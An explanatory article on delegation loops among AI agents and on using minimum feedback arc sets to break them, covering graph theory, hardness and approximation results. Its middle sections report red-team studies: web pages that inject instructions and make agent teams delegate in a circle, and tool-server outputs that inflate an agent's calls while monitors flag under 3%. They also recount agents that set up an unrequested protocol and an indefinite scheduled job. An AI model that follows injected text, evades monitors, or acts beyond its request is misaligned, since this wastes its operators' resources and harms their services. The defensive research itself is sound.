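# Minimum Feedback Arc Sets and Delegation Loops Among AI Agents

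## What are a delegation loop and a feedback arc set?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions such as running code, sending email, editing files and, in many systems, calling other agents. An agent delegates when it calls another agent to do a piece of work. Delegation lets a system split a large job among specialists, but it also makes loops possible. If two agents can call each other, work can pass between them indefinitely, and every pass costs money and may repeat an action in the outside world.

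Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a loop in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran a handful of agents on private Discord chat servers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One participant, who owned neither agent, told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer every message from the other with a comment and a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The two agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The exchange cost little, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the cost from growing.

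In graph theory, a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of one-way links whose removal leaves a network with no loops of any length. An operator could use it to stop runaway delegation by listing which agents can call which, computing the set, and withdrawing only those permissions. Ash and Flux don't require any computation, because removing either agent's permission to call the other would break the loop. When a dozen agents call one another along overlapping routes, the choice is no longer obvious, and a careless one removes links that the system needs.

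### Graphs, cycles and components

A directed graph consists of vertices, drawn as points, and edges, drawn as arrows from one vertex to another. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting vertex. A simple cycle repeats no vertex, except that it ends where it began. Every other cycle is made up of several simple cycles, so breaking all the simple cycles breaks the rest as well.

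A directed graph with no cycles is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A topological order lists a graph's vertices so that every edge points from an earlier vertex to a later one. A directed graph has such an order exactly when it has no cycles. Many agent systems need one to decide which agent runs first.

A strongly connected component is a maximal group of vertices that can all reach one another by following edges. Every cycle lies inside a single component, because the vertices on a cycle can all reach one another. An edge between two components is therefore not on any cycle, and removing it breaks no loops.

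A delegation graph has one vertex per agent and an edge from A to B if A can delegate to B. A delegation loop is a cycle in this graph that a run follows repeatedly. A run may never use some of the edges, so a graph can contain a cycle without a loop ever occurring. A loop can also be useful and end by design. Strands Agents' *Graph with Loops*, an example that ships with an agent framework, deliberately builds a cycle in which agents write, review and improve a text until it meets a quality standard. Dev Leader's *NDLRMAF016*, which documents a warning for programmers using another framework, states that cycles in agent graphs "always cause infinite execution at runtime" and tells programmers never to suppress the warning. The claim may well be right about the particular kind of graph the warning checks, but it is wrong about delegation graphs in general.

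Much of the research on agent teams uses a different graph, which is easy to confuse with the delegation graph. In *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among agents, an edge from one agent to another means that information flows in that direction. Even one ordinary delegation creates a cycle in a full graph of information flow, since the task goes out and the result comes back. This cycle is harmless because the work ends when the result arrives. The delegation graph leaves out returned results, so a testing agent that reports a failure to the coding agent that called it doesn't add an edge. There is an edge from the testing agent to the coding agent only if the testing agent can start a new coding job by itself. Ash and Flux had an edge in each direction because every message made the other agent start working again.

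### The graph and the record of a run

An execution trace records the invocations in one run. It never contains a cycle, even when the run repeats a loop many times, because each call is a new event with its own time and inputs. If a Coder calls a Tester, which calls the Coder again, the trace lists Coder (first call), Tester (first call), Coder (second call), and so on.

*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) formally models a trace as a rooted tree of events. Every event except the root has exactly one parent, the event that caused it, and a path leads from the root to every event. Each event has a timestamp, and timestamps must strictly increase along every path. An agent can extend the trace by emitting new events under an existing one. It can also invoke a sub-agent, which builds its own tree. When the sub-agent finishes or fails, the calling agent attaches that tree beneath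 the calling event, which must be earlier than the tree's root. Foldvik proves that any record built from a single event by these two operations, nested to any depth, is a tree of this kind.

The tree shape rules out cycles, and so do the timestamps, because the time would have to increase at every step around a cycle and still return to its starting value. The timestamp argument does not require each event to have a single parent. It therefore also applies to direct messages between agents outside the parent-and-child pattern, which Foldvik leaves for later work, as long as each cause precedes its effect.

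In a trace, a runaway loop appears as a branch that keeps getting deeper, with the same few agent names recurring along it. To see the cycle, one has to merge all invocations of the same agent into one vertex. *LCM* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their working context, describes an extreme case: an agent hands its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which does the same in turn, and none of the agents does any work. The trace is an endless chain of distinct invocations, but if all the identical copies count as one agent, the delegation graph is a single vertex with an edge to itself.

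Therefore, only the delegation graph can be cut. A trace has no cycles to remove, and its events have already happened. It can still show which edges a run used if it records causes. Foldvik gives two different trees whose events occur in the same order, so a chronological log alone is not enough to determine which call led to which. Shapira and colleagues ran into a version of this problem before their deliberate experiment. Two agents appeared to be answering each other without end, and their owner took Flux down in alarm. The messages looked like a loop in chronological order, but a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more.

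### Feedback arc sets, minimal and minimum

"Arc" is another word for a directed edge. *An Exact Method for the Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem*, by Baharev, Schichl and colleagues, defines a feedback arc set as a subset of a graph's edges that contains at least one edge of every cycle. Removing those edges breaks every cycle, so the remaining graph is acyclic. In symbols, for a graph G with vertex set V and edge set E, a set F of edges is a feedback arc set if the graph with vertices V and edges E − F is a DAG. The set of all edges always qualifies but isn't useful, so the interest is in small sets, where "small" can mean either minimal or minimum.

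In a graph of four agents, A, B, C and D, suppose there are five edges: A to B, B to C, C to A, B to D, and D to A. They form two simple cycles, one through A, B and C and one through A, B and D. Both cycles use the edge from A to B, so that edge alone is a minimum feedback arc set. Removing the edges from C to A and from D to A instead would also break both cycles, and putting either edge back would restore one of them. This pair is a minimal feedback arc set, which Cavallaro, Cutello and Pavone define in *Effective Heuristics for Finding Small Minimal Feedback Arc Set* as one where no edge can return to the graph without creating a cycle. The pair is twice the size of the minimum set, and in other graphs the gap can be much larger, although every minimum set is also minimal. The distinction matters in practice because one can reach a minimal set by starting with any feedback arc set and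 returning unneeded edges to the graph one at a time, whereas finding a minimum set is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method is fast on every graph.

Counting edges treats them all as equally dispensable, but in a system of agents they rarely are. In the weighted version, someone must assign each edge a weight for the loss its removal would cause, and the goal is to find the feedback arc set with the lowest total weight. Suppose that in the same graph, the edge from A to B carries nearly all the useful work and has weight 5, while the other four edges have weight 1 each. Removing A to B now has a weight of 5 and removing the pair has a total weight of 2, so the pair is the better choice even though it contains more edges.

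### Removing agents instead of links

Removing whole agents can also break every cycle. A feedback vertex set is a set of vertices whose removal, along with every edge that touches them, leaves an acyclic graph. Hecht (2021) covers both problems, and for exact solutions each can be converted into the other. Skiena, in *Feedback Edge/Vertex Set*, explains the difference with a scheduling example, where a cycle means that job A must precede B, B must precede C and C must precede A. The edge version drops individual constraints such as "A before B", while the vertex version drops entire jobs along with their constraints.

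Removing links between agents is gentler than removing the agents themselves. Every cycle through an agent leaves it along one of its outgoing edges, so removing only those edges breaks every cycle that removing the agent would. The agent can still accept work and do it, but it can no longer pass any on. Any solution that deletes agents can therefore be replaced by one that deletes only links. The replacement may delete more links than the original deleted agents, so a lower count does not mean a milder intervention. The benefit of keeping an agent is not always large, since an agent whose whole job is to coordinate others is of little use without its outgoing edges. If an agent is faulty or compromised, removing it may be the right choice. Operating systems sometimes do the equivalent when they abort some processes to resolve a deadlock, which is a cycle of processes each waiting for the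 next.

### A six-agent example

Consider a software team of six agents: Planner, Researcher, Coder, Tester, Reviewer and Deployer. Work enters at the Planner. The delegation graph has nine edges.

| Delegation edge | What the caller hands over |
|---|---|
| Planner → Researcher | a question about the existing code or its requirements |
| Researcher → Planner | a request to re-plan in the light of a finding |
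| Planner → Coder | a feature to write |
| Coder → Tester | new code to test |
| Tester → Coder | a failing test to fix |
| Coder → Reviewer | finished code to review |
| Reviewer → Coder | changes to make |
| Reviewer → Deployer | approved code to release |
| Deployer → Planner | a failed release that needs a new plan |

Each row is a fresh piece of work that the first agent can start on the second. The graph has four simple cycles:

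- Planner → Researcher → Planner
- Coder → Tester → Coder
- Coder → Reviewer → Coder
- Planner → Coder → Reviewer → Deployer → Planner

The three cycles of length two are easy to spot, and at least two of them, test-and-fix and review-and-revise, are normal parts of writing software. The fourth cycle is easier to miss. Whoever configured the Deployer added a sensible-looking edge for failed releases, which completed a cycle through four agents. In a bad run, the team could repeatedly plan, code, review and release the same broken feature, affecting a live service each time.

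All six agents belong to one strongly connected component because each can reach every other. For instance, the Tester reaches the Researcher through the Coder, Reviewer, Deployer and Planner. Each of the nine edges lies on a cycle, so none can be ruled out at the start. The vertex version of the problem, which removes agents instead of edges, works poorly here. Removing one agent is not enough, since the Planner–Researcher and Coder–Tester cycles share no agent. Removing two can be enough, but every pair that works includes the Coder, which a software team needs.

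Listing the cycles by hand works for a graph this small but soon becomes impractical as the graph grows. Baharev and colleagues point out that even a sparse graph, one with few edges for its number of vertices, can have exponentially many simple cycles.

### An old problem and an untried use

Richard Karp included the feedback arc set problem in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems, which helped found computational complexity theory. Engineers have since used feedback arc sets to analyse circuits and chemical plants, and statisticians have used them to turn contradictory pairwise comparisons into a ranking.

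Loops among agents are much more recent, but researchers have documented them too. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit across 47 projects. Their tool, IAL-SCAN, is similar to the method in question. It builds a directed graph from a project's code, keeps the edges that could take part in repetition, and computes the strongly connected components. The vertices are parts of the program, such as model calls and loop conditions, rather than agents as in a delegation graph. The tool then checks whether a limit covers the repeated path in each component and reports the components where none does. It doesn't choose edges to remove, which fits the researchers' view that loops in agent applications are common and often legitimate.

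Other systems do break cycles among agents, but for a different purpose. *Cut the Crap* (2024) presents AgentPrune, a method for reducing the messages that agents exchange. Within each round of discussion, the agents must run in a topological order, so the message graph for that round has to be acyclic. AgentPrune finds a cycle, deletes a random edge from it, and repeats until no cycles are left. The deleted edges form a feedback arc set, but the method does not try to minimize its size, and the set may not even be minimal. In the four-agent graph above, the procedure might first delete C to A and then delete A to B to break the other cycle, even though deleting A to B alone would have broken both. Removing the cycles within a round also does not stop a conversation from continuing, because agents can still answer one another in the next round.

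*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the order more carefully. It builds a new message graph in every round. When that graph has cycles, it orders the agents by repeatedly choosing the one with the fewest incoming edges from agents not yet placed. The edges that point backwards in this order form a feedback arc set, as they would in any order. DyTopo keeps those edges and uses the order only to arrange messages in the agents' prompts. *TopoDIM* (2026) requires two kinds of connection between agents to stay acyclic but lets edges that carry feedback connect any agents. All three systems work on messages, and none of them removes one agent's ability to call another.

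As of December 2026, no published agent system appears to compute a minimum feedback arc set over its delegation graph, though some company may do so privately. The standard graph library igraph already has a *feedback arc set* function, which accepts edge weights and returns a set of edges to remove, either one with the lowest possible total weight or a quick approximation. But in the open literature the idea is still a proposal, and nobody seems to have run the function on a real delegation graph, removed those edges, and reported how the agents performed afterwards.

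## How often do agent loops run away, and what damage do they do?

Nobody appears to have published how often loops run away in working agent systems. Companies have little reason to publicise such failures, and a loop that somebody stops after a few minutes rarely leaves a public trace. The available evidence comes from a scan of open-source code, a few experiments and one accident whose cost is known. Loops can do serious damage, but many run inside a single agent, where cutting links between agents would not stop them.

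### Loops in open-source code

Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects with IAL-SCAN, a tool that examines code without running it. The projects are Python applications with at least one star on GitHub, and they total about 33 million lines of code. The researchers left out tutorials and the agent frameworks themselves.

The tool first translates each project into a common vocabulary of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits. It needs this step because frameworks often hide repetition. In LangGraph, for example, a programmer can create a cycle by declaring an edge between two named steps, without writing an ordinary loop. When the researchers switched off the tool's support for frameworks, it raised 276 alarms instead of 74 and found fewer of the real loops.

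IAL-SCAN builds a graph from these elements and examines its strongly connected components. It leaves out edges that represent exits, since they show how repetition might end. It first selects every component with more than one vertex and any single vertex that has an edge to itself. It then keeps only those that the program can reach from an agent's starting point and that lead to something that costs money or makes stored data grow.

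To pass the tool's final check, a loop needs a limit on the repeated path itself, not just somewhere near it. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending an agent's work back for revision, and each revision can take at most ten turns. The number of revisions still has no limit. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit either. In the open-source project Bisheng, a loop keeps calling a model as long as the model's output includes another web search request. The code adds each request to the message history and sends the longer history with the next call. No counter or timeout forces the loop to end.

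This procedure gave 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code behind each of these and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The six false alarms were also real cycles, but each had a limit that the tool missed, such as a default of three iterations.

Hou and colleagues sorted the confirmed loops by pattern. The last column below is a rough reading of where each pattern usually runs.

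| Pattern | Loops | Share | Projects | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 25.0% | 10 | inside one agent |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 23.5% | 11 | inside one agent |
| Conversation among several agents | 14 | 20.6% | 13 | between agents |
| Workflow loop | 9 | 13.2% | 8 | either |
| Message that re-enters the system | 7 | 10.3% | 2 | either |
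| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 7.4% | 4 | mostly between agents |

Of the 68 loops, 19 (28%) run between agents, through conversation, delegation or evaluator feedback, and 33 (49%) are retries or tool calls. The split is approximate, because an evaluator may be a simple function rather than an agent, and some frameworks let a programmer wrap one agent as a tool for another, which makes a delegation look like a tool call. If the other 16, which are workflow and message loops, all ran between agents, the share between agents would rise to just over half. Removing delegation edges would therefore leave roughly half of the 68 loops in place, and possibly closer to three quarters.

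The problem between agents looks more important when we count projects instead of loops. Unlimited conversation among agents appeared in 13 projects, more than any other pattern, while all seven message re-entry loops came from two projects.

### From a flaw to a runaway

Of the tool's 74 alarms, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Precision does not measure how many loops the tool missed, and a tool that raised only one alarm would score 100% if that alarm was correct. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues checked the extra alarms from two other AI-based methods and found seven real loops that IAL-SCAN had not reported. They made this comparison only in the 264 projects where IAL-SCAN had already found a candidate, so the number of loops it missed in the other 6,285 is unknown.

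The filtering step is also somewhat unstable. In two repeat runs, the tool found the same 340 candidates, but the language model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

The rate is 47 out of 6,549 projects, or 0.7%. This is a minimum for one kind of flaw in one collection of code, not the chance that an agent system runs away. It also isn't a rate for multi-agent systems, because the collection includes single-agent programs, which cannot have a loop between agents. Private systems may be better or worse. One of the confirmed loops is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes for developers to build on, so the flaw isn't confined to hobby projects.

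A loop without a limit can also run for years without trouble. LiteRAG, another project in the scan, has a planner that calls a model for a plan and calls it again whenever the code cannot read the answer. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then the average number of calls is 1/p, and the chance that the first n all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.9, the planner makes about 1.1 calls on average, and the chance that the first ten all fail is one in ten billion.

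Attempts are often not independent. If something in the input makes a readable plan impossible, p is zero for that input and the loop never ends, even if the planner worked well on earlier inputs. Ordinary testing can easily miss this if the testers don't think to try such an input.

Some agent loops run away in practice. Hou and colleagues cite complaints from users, including a 2024 report that allowing delegation in the CrewAI framework led to an infinite loop. Complaints can't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many users had no trouble.

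The two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues is weak evidence that spontaneous loops were uncommon, at least in early 2026. Their six agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and could act without a human prompt through check-ins every 30 minutes or scheduled jobs. They very rarely used either to pursue a goal unless a person told them to, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Even the exchange between Ash and Flux began at a participant's request. But the scheduling software was faulty for much of the trial, and six agents are too few to support a general claim. Agents that act more independently would presumably have more opportunities to loop.

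### Circular delegation caused from outside

An attacker can also trigger a loop deliberately. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested whether web page content could lead a team of agents into circular delegation, an attack they call the Telephone Loop.

Their team ran on CrewAI and had seven agents: a dispatcher, an agent in charge of passwords, and five specialists for work such as shopping and research. The specialists could delegate to one another. If each could call all the others, the delegation graph among those five had 20 edges and 84 simple cycles. Breaking every cycle would have meant removing at least ten edges, because each of the ten pairs formed its own two-edge cycle.

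The attacker controlled only some web pages that the agents visited during an ordinary shopping task, and could not change the agents' code, tools or instructions. None of the agents was malicious. The pages led one agent to delegate to another, which then delegated back to the first while the original request was still unanswered. CrewAI could not handle the unanswered request, and the run crashed. Malla and Siby counted this crash as a successful attack.

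The study included 144 trials, twelve for each combination of four models and three conditions. In the hardened condition, every agent had extra instructions to verify commands and ignore directions in outside content. In the reasoning condition, agents used a CrewAI setting that makes them plan before they act.

| Model | Standard instructions | Hardened instructions | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
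| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With standard instructions, the attack succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across the three models it could affect. It never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which warned of a suspicious request in 92% of runs and ended the task without a warning in the rest. Without hardened instructions, however, the model gave the attacker some information about the team before refusing to continue, and Malla and Siby suspect that a less conspicuous attempt would get further.

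Hardening cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's crashes from twelve in twelve trials to one, which is very unlikely to be chance. Crashes fell from ten to eight for GPT-5.2 and from seven to five for GPT-5.4, but a difference of two trials in twelve could easily be luck, so the experiment doesn't establish that hardening helped those models. The reasoning mode helped none of the three.

The GPT models also gave no warning in any trial, even when they did not complete the loop. An operator would have seen either nothing unusual or a crash with a technical error message, and might not have suspected an attack.

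The experiment included a single-agent version of the system with the same task, model, tools and browser. Malla and Siby did not run the Telephone Loop on it because a lone agent has nobody to delegate to, so its immunity is true by definition and not an experimental result. They ran two other attacks on both versions, and neither version was always safer. In an attack aimed at stealing login session data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the data in 6% of runs as a single agent and 58% as a team, while GPT-5.2 leaked it in 75% of runs as a single agent and 47% as a team.

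These results are good evidence that outside text can close a cycle that the delegation graph permits. They are weaker evidence about runaway delegation, because the crash stopped the loop almost as soon as it formed, and nobody measured the damage a longer one would have done. A framework that didn't crash on the unanswered request might have let the agents continue. The rates may also be out of date, since none of the four models is now its maker's newest, and within each family the attack succeeded less often against the newer model.

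### Loops inside a single agent

The accident with the known cost involved no delegation and no attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and write its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

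The agent was making more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. Even if someone had stopped it after ten minutes, it would already have spent about $8,000. The case also fits the pattern of a retry loop that works until it receives an input on which it cannot succeed.

Nothing in the account suggests that this agent called another one. Its delegation graph would be a single vertex with no edges, so its minimum feedback arc set would be empty. Computing that set in advance would not have prevented the loop.

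Attackers can also prolong such loops. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied one agent connected to one tool server, a program that carries out agents' tool requests. They altered the text the server returned so that the agent made a long series of wordy calls before getting the result it needed. Earlier attacks of this type mostly tried to make a model write one very long answer, so the maximum answer length limited the damage. The total length of a series of calls can be many times that maximum.

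In the paper, the attack raised Mistral Large's average output on the BFCL benchmark from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The factor is so large partly because the normal answers were so short. Across six models and two benchmarks, the smallest increase was 65-fold. The attack produced between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query, so a single query could use about as many tokens as Ash and Flux did in nine days.

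In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent went through the long series of calls and still completed the user's task, so someone who checked only the final answer would have noticed nothing wrong. Software that monitored the agent's output or the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, on simple requests that needed only one tool, so the figures for a commercial system could be quite different.

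### Four kinds of harm

Hou and colleagues also labelled each of the 68 confirmed loops with the harms it could cause. They judged that 65 could run up large bills, 65 could tie up a model so that others cannot use it, 19 could overfill the model's context (the text it can take in at once), and 5 could exhaust an outside service's quota. They based these judgments on reading the code and did not measure any damage.

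Cost is the most obvious harm, and it can grow faster than the number of rounds. Suppose each round of the loop adds k tokens to a conversation, and the system sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. After n rounds, the model has read k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens. With 500 new tokens per round, that is 27,500 tokens after ten rounds and about 2.5 million after a hundred, or about ninety times as many tokens for ten times as many rounds. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, and an agent that starts each job with a fresh context avoids most of this growth. Agents that each call many others can also run up a large bill without any cycle, so a large bill does not prove that there was a loop.

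As a loop continues, its history can outgrow the model's context window. The run may then fail, which ends the loop, but many systems instead shorten or summarise older messages and carry on. This can prolong the loop if the summary omits that the same step has already failed repeatedly, because nothing in the context then indicates that the model should try something else.

Denial of service means a system stops serving the people who depend on it. The Telephone Loop caused this directly by crashing the run. A loop can also slow down unrelated work. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary requests on the same machines as their attack, the ordinary requests slowed to about half their normal speed. The attacked queries took up between 35% and 74% of the memory that the models use to keep track of text in progress, compared with less than 1% normally. Total energy use rose by a factor of roughly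 100 to 560. Loops can also do harm through shared quotas. If a looping agent uses up a company's daily allowance of web searches, it stops every other agent that needs one.

Repeated actions in the outside world are the hardest harm to measure. Hou and colleagues warn about them, but their harm categories cover only resource use, so the scan gives no estimate of how many loops could send duplicate emails or overwrite records. The risk is real, since the accounting agent disrupted transactions as well as spending money. A loop can also leave something running after it ends, like the job Flux scheduled to check for messages from Ash.

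This kind of harm depends more on what the agents can change than on how long the loop runs. An agent can read a file a hundred times without changing anything, but making the same payment twice is already a problem. In the six-agent software team, if the Coder and the Tester worked on a private copy of the code, they could pass a failing test back and forth fifty times and waste only tokens and time. The loop through the Deployer could damage a live service on its second pass, when the bill was still a few dollars.

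## Why is the cheapest set of cuts hard to find?

For the six-agent software team, a computer can find the cheapest set of cuts by trying every possible set. The team's nine delegation edges form 2⁹ = 512 sets, and checking them all takes a moment. With 60 edges there are about 10¹⁸ sets, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 36 years. Each further edge doubles the time.

Nobody has found a fast method that finds a minimum feedback arc set in every graph, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists. The huge number of candidate sets doesn't by itself make the problem hard. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes without trying them all.

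### NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Trying every set of edges takes 2ᵐ steps for m edges, which eventually outgrows any fixed power.

The theory works with yes-or-no questions, so suppose we ask whether removing at most k edges can break every cycle in a graph. If the answer is yes, a list of those edges is a short proof. A computer can check it by deleting the edges and looking for a topological order, which takes about as long as reading the graph. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time.

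A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. People have worked for decades on thousands of NP problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design without finding an efficient algorithm. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has one. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. AI systems settled many famous problems in theoretical computer science in autumn 2026, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) pointed out that none of the results in October's large release brought P versus NP any closer to being settled.

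Because the problem is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm finds the minimum on every graph unless P = NP, but a particular graph may still be easy to solve.

### The reduction from vertex cover

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one can translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. For feedback arc sets, a suitable starting point is finding the smallest vertex cover of an undirected graph, which is NP-hard. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge.

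The translation has two steps:

1. Replace each vertex v with two vertices, v-in and v-out, and add an internal arc from v-in to v-out.
2. Replace each undirected edge between u and v with two crossing arcs, one from u-out to v-in and one from v-out to u-in.

The only arc that leaves v-in is v's internal arc. Any cycle that arrives at v-in must therefore continue through that internal arc.

If the original graph has a vertex cover of size k, the internal arcs of those k vertices form a feedback arc set in the new graph. Every cycle in the new graph passes through the internal arcs of at least two vertices that were neighbours in the original graph. The cover contains at least one of any two neighbours, so removing the k arcs breaks every cycle.

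Now suppose the new graph has a feedback arc set of size k. Any crossing arc in the set that enters v-in can be swapped for v's internal arc. Every cycle that uses the crossing arc also uses the internal arc, so the set still breaks every cycle and is no larger. After these swaps, the set contains only internal arcs. For each original edge between u and v, the new graph has a cycle u-in → u-out → v-in → v-out → u-in, so the set must include the internal arc of u or v. The vertices whose internal arcs are in the set therefore cover every edge. If the swaps produced duplicates, the cover has fewer than k vertices, and adding any others brings it up to k.

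The triangle is small enough to check by hand. Call its corners X, Y and Z. One corner can't cover all three sides, because it doesn't touch the opposite side, but any two corners can. The new graph has six vertices, three internal arcs and six crossing arcs. It has five simple cycles, one through each pair of corners and one in each direction around all three. Removing the internal arcs of X and Y leaves no cycles, because the arcs from Z-out lead only to X-in and Y-in, which are now dead ends. Removing one arc is never enough, because an internal arc lies on only two of the three cycles through pairs of corners, and a crossing arc lies on only one. So the smallest vertex cover and the smallest feedback arc set both have size 2.

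A computer can do this translation quickly for any graph. An efficient algorithm for minimum feedback arc sets would therefore solve vertex cover efficiently and, through it, every other problem in NP. Adding edge weights cannot make the problem easier, because the unweighted problem is the special case where every edge has weight 1.

### Approximating the minimum

If finding the minimum is too slow, an operator might accept a set that is provably close to it. An algorithm with an approximation ratio of 2 never returns a set that weighs more than twice the minimum. For general graphs, the best known ratio of an efficient algorithm grows in proportion to log n log log n, where n is the number of vertices. Paul Seymour found the method behind this ratio in the 1990s, and Even, Naor, Schieber and Sudan developed it further. Ghorbani and Mnich (2026), in *A 9/4-Approximation for Directed Feedback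 Vertex Sets in Quasi-Transitive Digraphs*, still list the ratio as the best.

The method starts with an easier problem in which an edge can be partly cut. Each edge e has a weight wₑ and gets a length xₑ between 0 (keep it) and 1 (cut it). The aim is to minimise the total of wₑxₑ while the lengths around every cycle add up to at least 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. There may be exponentially many cycles, but the solver doesn't have to list them, because a shortest-path search can find a cycle shorter than 1 if one exists.

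Let F be the lowest fractional cost. Every real feedback arc set is also a valid fractional solution, so F is never more than the true minimum, but it can be less. In the graph built from the triangle, suppose each of the three internal arcs has length ½. Every cycle contains at least two of them, so every cycle has length at least 1 and the solution is valid. Its total cost is 1.5, while the cheapest real feedback arc set costs 2.

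The algorithm then treats the lengths as distances. If two vertices A and B can reach each other, the trip from A to B and back contains a cycle, so its length is at least 1 and one direction must be at least ½. Suppose the distance from A to B is at least ½. One region contains the vertices within some radius of A, travelling forward from it, and another contains the vertices from which B is within some radius. If neither radius exceeds ¼, the regions cannot overlap, so at least one contains no more than half of the fractional cost, and the algorithm uses that one.

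If the region surrounds A, the algorithm cuts every edge that leaves it; if it surrounds B, the algorithm cuts every edge that enters it. No cycle can then cross the boundary, because it would have to both leave and enter the region. The algorithm repeats this inside and outside the region until no cycles are left.

We still need to find a radius where the boundary edges have a small total weight. Let V(r) be the fractional cost within radius r, counting only the part of each edge that the region has reached, plus a small starting amount F/n. Let c(r) be the total weight of the edges the algorithm would cut at radius r. As the region grows, V increases at the rate c(r). If c(r) were greater than a·V(r) at every radius up to ¼, V would grow by a factor of more than e^(a/4). But V starts at F/n and cannot exceed 2F, so it can grow by a factor of at most 2n. Setting a = 4 ln(2n) gives a contradiction,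 so at some radius up to ¼, c(r) is at most 4 ln(2n) times V(r).

Each piece of fractional cost can fall in the smaller region only about log n times, because the cost of the surrounding part halves each time. Multiplying the two logarithms gives a ratio of order (log n)². Seymour chose the radius according to how evenly the cut divides the graph, which reduces one of the logarithms to log log n.

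This guarantee is weak on a graph of tens of agents. For 30 agents, ln n × ln ln n is about 4.2. If the minimum is five edges and the hidden constant is 1, the guarantee allows the algorithm to remove 20, and the constants in the argument above suggest that the real limit is higher. *Simple Proof of Hardness of Feedback Vertex Set* (Guruswami and Lee, 2016) gives another form of the ratio, which depends on F instead of n and is better when a few cuts are enough. With F = 5, ln F × ln ln F is about 0.77. A ratio below 1 would require removing fewer edges than the minimum, which is impossible, so the formula can't be used at this size without its constant.

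The fractional solution itself is more useful for a small graph. If every edge has weight 1 and F is 5.3, any feedback arc set needs at least six edges, so a set of six must be a minimum, however it was found. Exact solvers can often handle graphs of this size anyway.

### No constant ratio

A ratio that stayed the same for every graph, even 10 or 100, would be much more attractive for large networks. The case against achieving such a ratio efficiently first relied on the unique games conjecture. In a unique game, each edge of a graph has a rule that determines the label on one end from the label on the other, and the goal is to label the vertices so that as many rules as possible hold. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the rules can hold at once from games where only a tiny fraction can.

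*Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra, 2008) proved that if the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for feedback arc sets unless P = NP. A 2011 paper with the same main title, by Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, extended the work. It showed that it is hard to distinguish graphs where removing a small fraction γ of the edges breaks every cycle from graphs where this takes at least a fraction ½ − γ. If γ is 1%, the first kind needs at most 1% of its edges removed and the second at least 49%. An efficient algorithm with a ratio of 40 would remove at most 40% of the edges from the first kind and at least 49% from the second, so it would distinguish them. Making γ smaller rules out any other constant in the same way.

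Guruswami and Lee found a simpler proof for the version that removes vertices. Their easy graphs consist mostly of k groups arranged in a ring, with edges running only from each group to the next, plus a small fraction ε of stray vertices. Removing one group and the strays breaks every cycle. In their hard graphs, every set containing a fraction ε of the vertices includes a cycle, so breaking every cycle requires removing nearly all the vertices. With k = 10 and ε = 1%, removing at most 11% of the vertices is enough in an easy graph, while a hard graph requires removing more than 99%. The vertex-splitting trick from the triangle example extends this result to removing edges.

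Some sources still call the question open. Hecht, Gonciarz and Horvát (2021), in *Tight Localizations of Feedback Sets*, wrote that neither a constant-ratio algorithm nor a proof against one was known, and suggested that a ratio of 2 might be achievable. They were right that nobody had ruled out a constant ratio without assuming the conjecture. The best unconditional result was that achieving a ratio below about 1.36 is NP-hard, which follows from the same result for vertex cover. They were wrong, though, to argue that the result by Guruswami and colleagues doesn't apply to feedback arc sets because it concerns the edges that remain. The gap between 1% and 49% is in the number of edges removed.

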